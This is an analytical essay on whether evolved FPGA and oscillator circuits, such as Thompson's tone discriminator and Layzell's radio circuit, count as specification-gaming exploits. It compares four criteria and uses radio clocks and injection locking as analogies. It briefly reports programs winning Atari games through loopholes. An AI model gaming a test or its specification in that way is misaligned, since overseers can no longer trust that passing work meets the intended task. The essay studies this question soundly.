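The four criteria often lead to different verdicts on the same circuit. The table lists them as task (whether the circuit did its task), design model (whether it relied on behaviour outside the design model), robustness (whether it still works when conditions change) and acceptance (whether its designers would accept it). "Undetermined" means that the verdict depends on a fact nobody reported or a requirement nobody stated.

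| Circuit | Task | Design model | Robustness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone discriminator | Not an exploit: told the tones apart | Exploit: unclocked loops, timing absent from the logic diagram | Undetermined: no list of chips or temperatures | Not an exploit: Thompson wanted free use of the physics |
| Typical self-oscillating circuit | Not an exploit: right frequency and amplitude | Exploit: simulation did not reproduce it | Undetermined: up to 30% off with new transistors, no tolerance stated | Not an exploit: counted as a success |
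| Radio circuit | Exploit: weak, unsteady signal | Undetermined: ordinary physics, but a source outside the board | Undetermined: no reported test without computers | Exploit: not counted as an oscillator |
| Circuit that needed the oscilloscope | Not an exploit: worked while connected | Undetermined: depends on whether the model includes the oscilloscope | Exploit: stopped without the instrument | Undetermined: no verdict reported |
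| Oscillator that stopped with the soldering iron | Not an exploit: oscillated until then | Exploit: simulation did not reproduce such circuits | Exploit: a small disturbance stopped it | Undetermined: no verdict on the fault reported |
| Whitley and colleagues' pulse oscillator | Undetermined: right count, irregular pulses | Exploit: no clock, not digital | Undetermined: dead on two other chips, but the task named no others | Not an exploit: presented as a reproduction of Thompson's result |

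A row splits if one criterion makes the circuit an exploit and another clears it. That happens in every row except the radio circuit's.

### The rows that split

The tone discriminator and the typical self-oscillating circuit are exploits only under the design-model criterion. Calling the discriminator an exploit therefore requires either relying on design convention or supplying a list of conditions that Thompson didn't. Such a list would also determine whether the self-oscillating circuit counts as robust. For example, it would have to include differences between transistors for a factory that buys them by the thousand, but not for a researcher studying one board with one set of ten.

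The task and robustness criteria give different verdicts on the oscillators that depended on a soldering iron because nobody had specified how long an oscillator has to run, and each criterion implies a different length of time. Bird and Layzell write that some oscillators "worked successfully" until someone disconnected the iron. The fitness test took its readings over 2 milliseconds, so an oscillator that ran for an hour before stopping would have lasted nearly two million times as long as the test, but a user would still call it unreliable.

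Bird and Layzell do not say what the circuits that needed the oscilloscope were meant to do, or whether they were oscillators. The fault in these circuits is easy to miss, because anyone who checks one with the oscilloscope alone will always find it working, since the instrument is part of the circuit.

Whitley and colleagues describe their pulse oscillator's waveform as upside-down, with dips where one would expect peaks, but say that it "still completes the task". Later runs also produced waveforms the right way up. The inversion does no harm, but the irregular timing might. The circuit achieved the target frequency during the test if "frequency" means the number of pulses in a second, but not if it means a regular rhythm. They conclude that they reproduced Thompson's millisecond oscillator, although they leave the instability for further research.

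The task and acceptance verdicts do not contradict each other in any of the six rows, which is unsurprising because designers usually accept what they asked for. All the disagreements come from the design model or from robustness. But changing the facts of the radio case one at a time can make task and acceptance disagree too.

### A perfect relay

Suppose one of Layzell's circuits had picked up a strong, steady 25 kHz signal from a nearby computer and passed it on at 100 millivolts. This is roughly how Salon told the popular story of the radio.

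The perfect relay provides 25 kHz at the output pin, but it is not an oscillator in the engineer's sense. Neither the score nor the success test could distinguish it from one, so whether it did the task depends on whether the task was to produce that signal or to build an oscillator.

Whether the relay counts as robust also depends on whether it is judged as an oscillator or a receiver. An oscillator should not be affected when someone turns off a computer across the room, but a receiver needs a transmitter. Layzell would presumably have rejected the relay because it takes its timing from the computer, but a colleague who needed a 25 kHz signal for the afternoon might have been happy with it.

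### The relay sold with its transmitter

Suppose a company puts the perfect relay in a box with a small 25 kHz transmitter and sells the two as one product. The relay is unchanged, but the box needs only a power supply, so the box as a whole is an oscillator even by the strict definition. The customer also no longer depends on someone else's computer for the signal.

The box would be a silly product, because the transmitter already contains the oscillator the customer wants and a piece of wire could replace the relay. It would also be useless for Layzell's purpose. So the customer could reasonably accept the box while Layzell rejected it, even though both understood exactly how it worked.

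The arrangement becomes more sensible if one transmitter serves many receivers, and people already buy devices that work this way.

### Clocks that take the time from a radio station

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology broadcasts the time at 60 kHz from WWVB, a station near Fort Collins, Colorado. As Lombardi, Novick and colleagues (2009) describe in *WWVB Radio Controlled Clocks*, the station cuts its power to about a fiftieth once a second, for 0.2 seconds to send a 0 or 0.5 seconds to send a 1. A complete message giving the date and time takes a minute.

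According to NIST's *Help with WWVB Radio Controlled Clocks*, a radio-controlled clock contains a small receiver tuned to 60 kHz and a quartz crystal oscillator. Most models decode the signal once a day, usually at night when reception is best, and correct the time they display. For the rest of the day they run on the crystal. Without the signal, the clock is "just a regular quartz clock", typically accurate to within a second a day. That is an error of about 0.001%, while Layzell allowed his oscillators 1%.

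Nobody accuses these clocks of cheating, partly because the manufacturer declares that they depend on a signal. Lombardi and colleagues recommend labelling the clock as radio controlled and including an indicator of signal quality. They also advise against using a picture of a satellite dish, because the stations are on the ground. NIST objects to some manufacturers calling the product an "atomic clock", which isn't really true, since the atomic clock is at the station. Calling a perfect relay an oscillator would be a similar mistake, because the output would be right but the oscillator would be somewhere else.

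The other reason is that somebody maintains the source. Lombardi and colleagues list time stations in six countries, and a national agency is responsible for each one. NIST also posts notices about the station's condition, and in October 2024 it announced that the station was back at full power. By contrast, nobody in the Sussex laboratory had agreed to keep a computer running so that a nearby circuit could use its signal.

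NIST's advice on reception makes the perfect relay less far-fetched. NIST tells owners to keep their clocks at least one or two metres from computer monitors, because some monitors scan at or near 60 kHz and can interfere. So a computer can emit a signal at a fairly definite low frequency, strong enough to affect a nearby receiver, and Layzell's fitness function could reward a circuit for amplifying such a signal.

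### Oscillators that lock to another signal

In injection locking, the oscillator depends more closely on the outside signal, because the signal controls it continuously. Razavi, in *A Study of Injection Pulling and Locking in Oscillators*, traces the phenomenon to the seventeenth century, when Christiaan Huygens noticed that the pendulums of two clocks swung together if the clocks hung close together on the wall. He attributed this to vibrations passing through the wall.

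In an electronic oscillator, the signal has to come back in step after each trip round its loop. An injected signal with a slightly different frequency adds to the one in the loop and shifts its phase, that is, its position in the cycle. The loop can then keep in step only by running at a slightly different frequency. If the injected frequency is close enough, the oscillator settles on it exactly. For a weak injected signal, the condition is

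$$|f_{\text{inj}}-f_0|\le\frac{f_0}{2Q}\cdot\frac{I_{\text{inj}}}{I_{\text{osc}}}.$$

Here $f_0$ and $I_{\text{osc}}$ are the oscillator's own frequency and current, $f_{\text{inj}}$ and $I_{\text{inj}}$ are those of the injected signal, and $Q$ measures how sharply the circuit resonates. A 25 kHz oscillator with a $Q$ of 10 and an injected current a tenth as large as its own can lock to a signal up to $25{,}000/20\times0.1=125$ Hz away.

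If the injected signal stops, the oscillator drifts back to $f_0$ and keeps oscillating. In this example, its frequency would then be off by at most 0.5%, which still meets Layzell's standard of 1%. The perfect relay would have no 25 kHz output.

Engineers lock oscillators for several reasons. According to Razavi, locking to a clean source can greatly reduce an oscillator's phase noise, the small random errors in its timing. An oscillator can also lock to a signal at twice its frequency and so divide that frequency by two. *A Study of Injection Locking in Oscillators and Frequency Dividers* (Razavi and Razavi, 2023) discusses this use in 5G radios and very fast data links. They say the main drawback is that locking normally works only over a narrow range of frequencies, but they built a divider that locks to inputs from 24 to 73 GHz without tuning.

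The same sort of influence can also be a fault. In a radio transceiver, the power amplifier's large signal can leak through the chip or its package into an oscillator and pull it off its proper frequency. Engineers work to prevent this, but in other circuits they inject a signal on purpose. The two cases differ in whether the designer chose the source and arranged for it to be there.

Depending on a signal is legitimate if its source is declared and maintained. Both kinds of device keep running without their signal, but the dependence would be legitimate even if they didn't. An ordinary radio falls silent when the station goes off the air, and that doesn't make it an exploit. The ability to keep running matters only for deciding whether the device is an oscillator.

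If Layzell had labelled the perfect relay as needing a nearby computer and promised to leave one on, relying on the computer would have been as acceptable as relying on a clock. He still would not have learned from the relay how to get precise timing without capacitors.

### A shielded room

Suppose instead that the task had been to oscillate at 25 kHz in a shielded room, whose metal walls keep radio signals out. If Layzell had tested the circuits in that room, with no computer inside, the relay would have scored almost nothing and selection would have discarded it. If he had tested them on the open bench for convenience, the relay would have scored as well as a genuine oscillator and then failed in the shielded room. That would clearly be specification gaming, however "oscillator" was defined.

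The extra words still leave two cases unsettled. The motherboard needs a PC to set its switches, and the relay may still get its signal from that PC. The signal could travel through the air if the PC is in the room, or along the wires to the board if it is not. Metal walls also don't stop disturbances in the mains supply, so the oscillator that stopped with the soldering iron might still stop.

Each clause removes one loophole, and someone has to think of that loophole before writing the clause. Testing in the room where the circuit will be used is often easier than describing that room completely.

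### A discriminator for every chip

For the last change, suppose the original tone discriminator, with its unexplained timing, worked on every chip of its type at every permitted temperature. (The discriminator that Thompson and Layzell evolved on four chips comes close, but it had a clock.) Thompson's one serious reservation would no longer apply. The original discriminator would pass the robustness criterion and would count as an exploit only by the design-model criterion.

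Even that verdict might not last. If every chip has the same timing effect, Xilinx could measure it and add it to the data sheet, with the pulse length at which the output changes and the temperature range over which this holds. Designers could then rely on the effect as they rely on the logic functions. It would be part of the design model, and the same circuit would no longer count as an exploit.

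A circuit that works on every existing chip may still fail on later ones if it relies on a property that isn't in the data sheet. Xilinx promised its customers logic cells. It could have changed its manufacturing process in a way that kept the logic but removed the timing effect, and customers would have had no grounds for complaint. Relying on a property of the silicon is therefore legitimate under the same two conditions as a clock's reliance on a radio station. Somebody has to declare the property and commit to maintaining it.

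Elektor imagines the opposite change, in which an FPGA contains its own fitness test and reprograms itself as needed. The resulting circuit might work only in one place on that one chip. Someone who wanted a circuit that nobody could copy would consider its failure on every other chip an advantage.

### What the verdicts depend on

In these variations, the verdicts change when someone settles one of three matters that the original tasks left at least partly open.

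Whether a circuit counts as an exploit depends partly on whether the task names an output or a mechanism. Thompson's task named an output, while Layzell's implied a mechanism, since an oscillator makes its own wave. If Thompson had required clocked logic, his circuit would have broken the rules, and if Layzell had asked for 25 kHz at the output pin by any means, a circuit that perfectly relayed an outside signal would have been a good answer.

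Another is the range of conditions in which the circuit has to work, which is hard to state in full. Whitley and colleagues, summarising earlier research, mention humidity and proximity to FM radio stations among the things that evolved circuits came to depend on. Few engineers would think to specify proximity to a radio station for a circuit that isn't a radio.

Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly enough to include the environment in which a system learns. In that sense, the computers in the laboratory were part of what Layzell specified, although he hadn't put them there for the circuits to use. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Krakovna and colleagues' article distinguishes the design of a specification from its implementation. A designer can have the right idea of the task and still implement it on a false assumption about the environment. Layzell may have had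 a clear idea of an oscillator but tested for one on the assumption that a strong, steady 25 kHz signal must have started on the board.

Whether something counts as an exploit also depends on whose purpose we judge it by. Krakovna and colleagues point out, for example, that researchers who use Atari games to test learning algorithms need not mind if a program wins through a loophole. The customer and Layzell disagree about the boxed relay because the customer wants a signal, while Layzell wants to know how to make one.

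The criteria are less independent than they looked, because they all start from the experimenters' words. The task criterion uses those words as they stand. The design-model criterion adds a permitted mechanism, the robustness criterion adds a range of conditions, and the acceptance criterion adds a purpose.

### Whether the disagreement is only verbal

If that is right, the disagreement may be merely verbal. Asking whether a circuit is an exploit would be like asking whether a town is far away without saying from where. Once people agree on the mechanism, the conditions and the purpose, anyone who knows the facts should reach the same verdict. For example, the perfect relay fails if the task is to generate a 25 kHz wave on Layzell's bench for at least a minute, but succeeds if the task is to have 25 kHz at the output pin for a minute. Both verdicts are consistent with the same account of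 how the circuit works.

This explains much of the argument over Thompson's circuit. Its admirers and critics can agree on every measurement and disagree only about whether to add a rule about mechanism.

But somebody still has to choose the fuller version of the task, and what the experimenters wrote may not settle it. If a detail never occurred to Layzell, he made no decision about it. His treatment of mains hum suggests what he would have said about a steady signal from a computer, but it doesn't show that he had already ruled one out.

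Experimenters also have a good reason not to list every permitted mechanism in advance, since they may hope to find an unknown one. Bird and Layzell point out that constraints would make evolved circuits easier to understand, but would also remove any advantages of unconventional design.

The choice also affects whether a circuit goes on a list of failures, whether a run counts as a success, and whether the test needs repair. Two people may agree that the perfect relay does one version of the task and not the other, yet disagree about which version should be used to judge Layzell's experiment. They need reasons for preferring one version, such as what he was trying to find out, rather than another definition.

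The verbal reading is therefore mostly right about the two famous cases. Thompson wrote down his task and his reasons for leaving the mechanism open, and the real radio circuits were too weak and unsteady to succeed on either version of their task. The verbal reading works less well for the oscillator that stopped when the soldering iron was unplugged. One engineer might say that any oscillator must keep working when a neighbour unplugs an appliance, and another that an experimental circuit need not. They could agree on all the facts and the meaning of every word, and no measurement would show that either was wrong.
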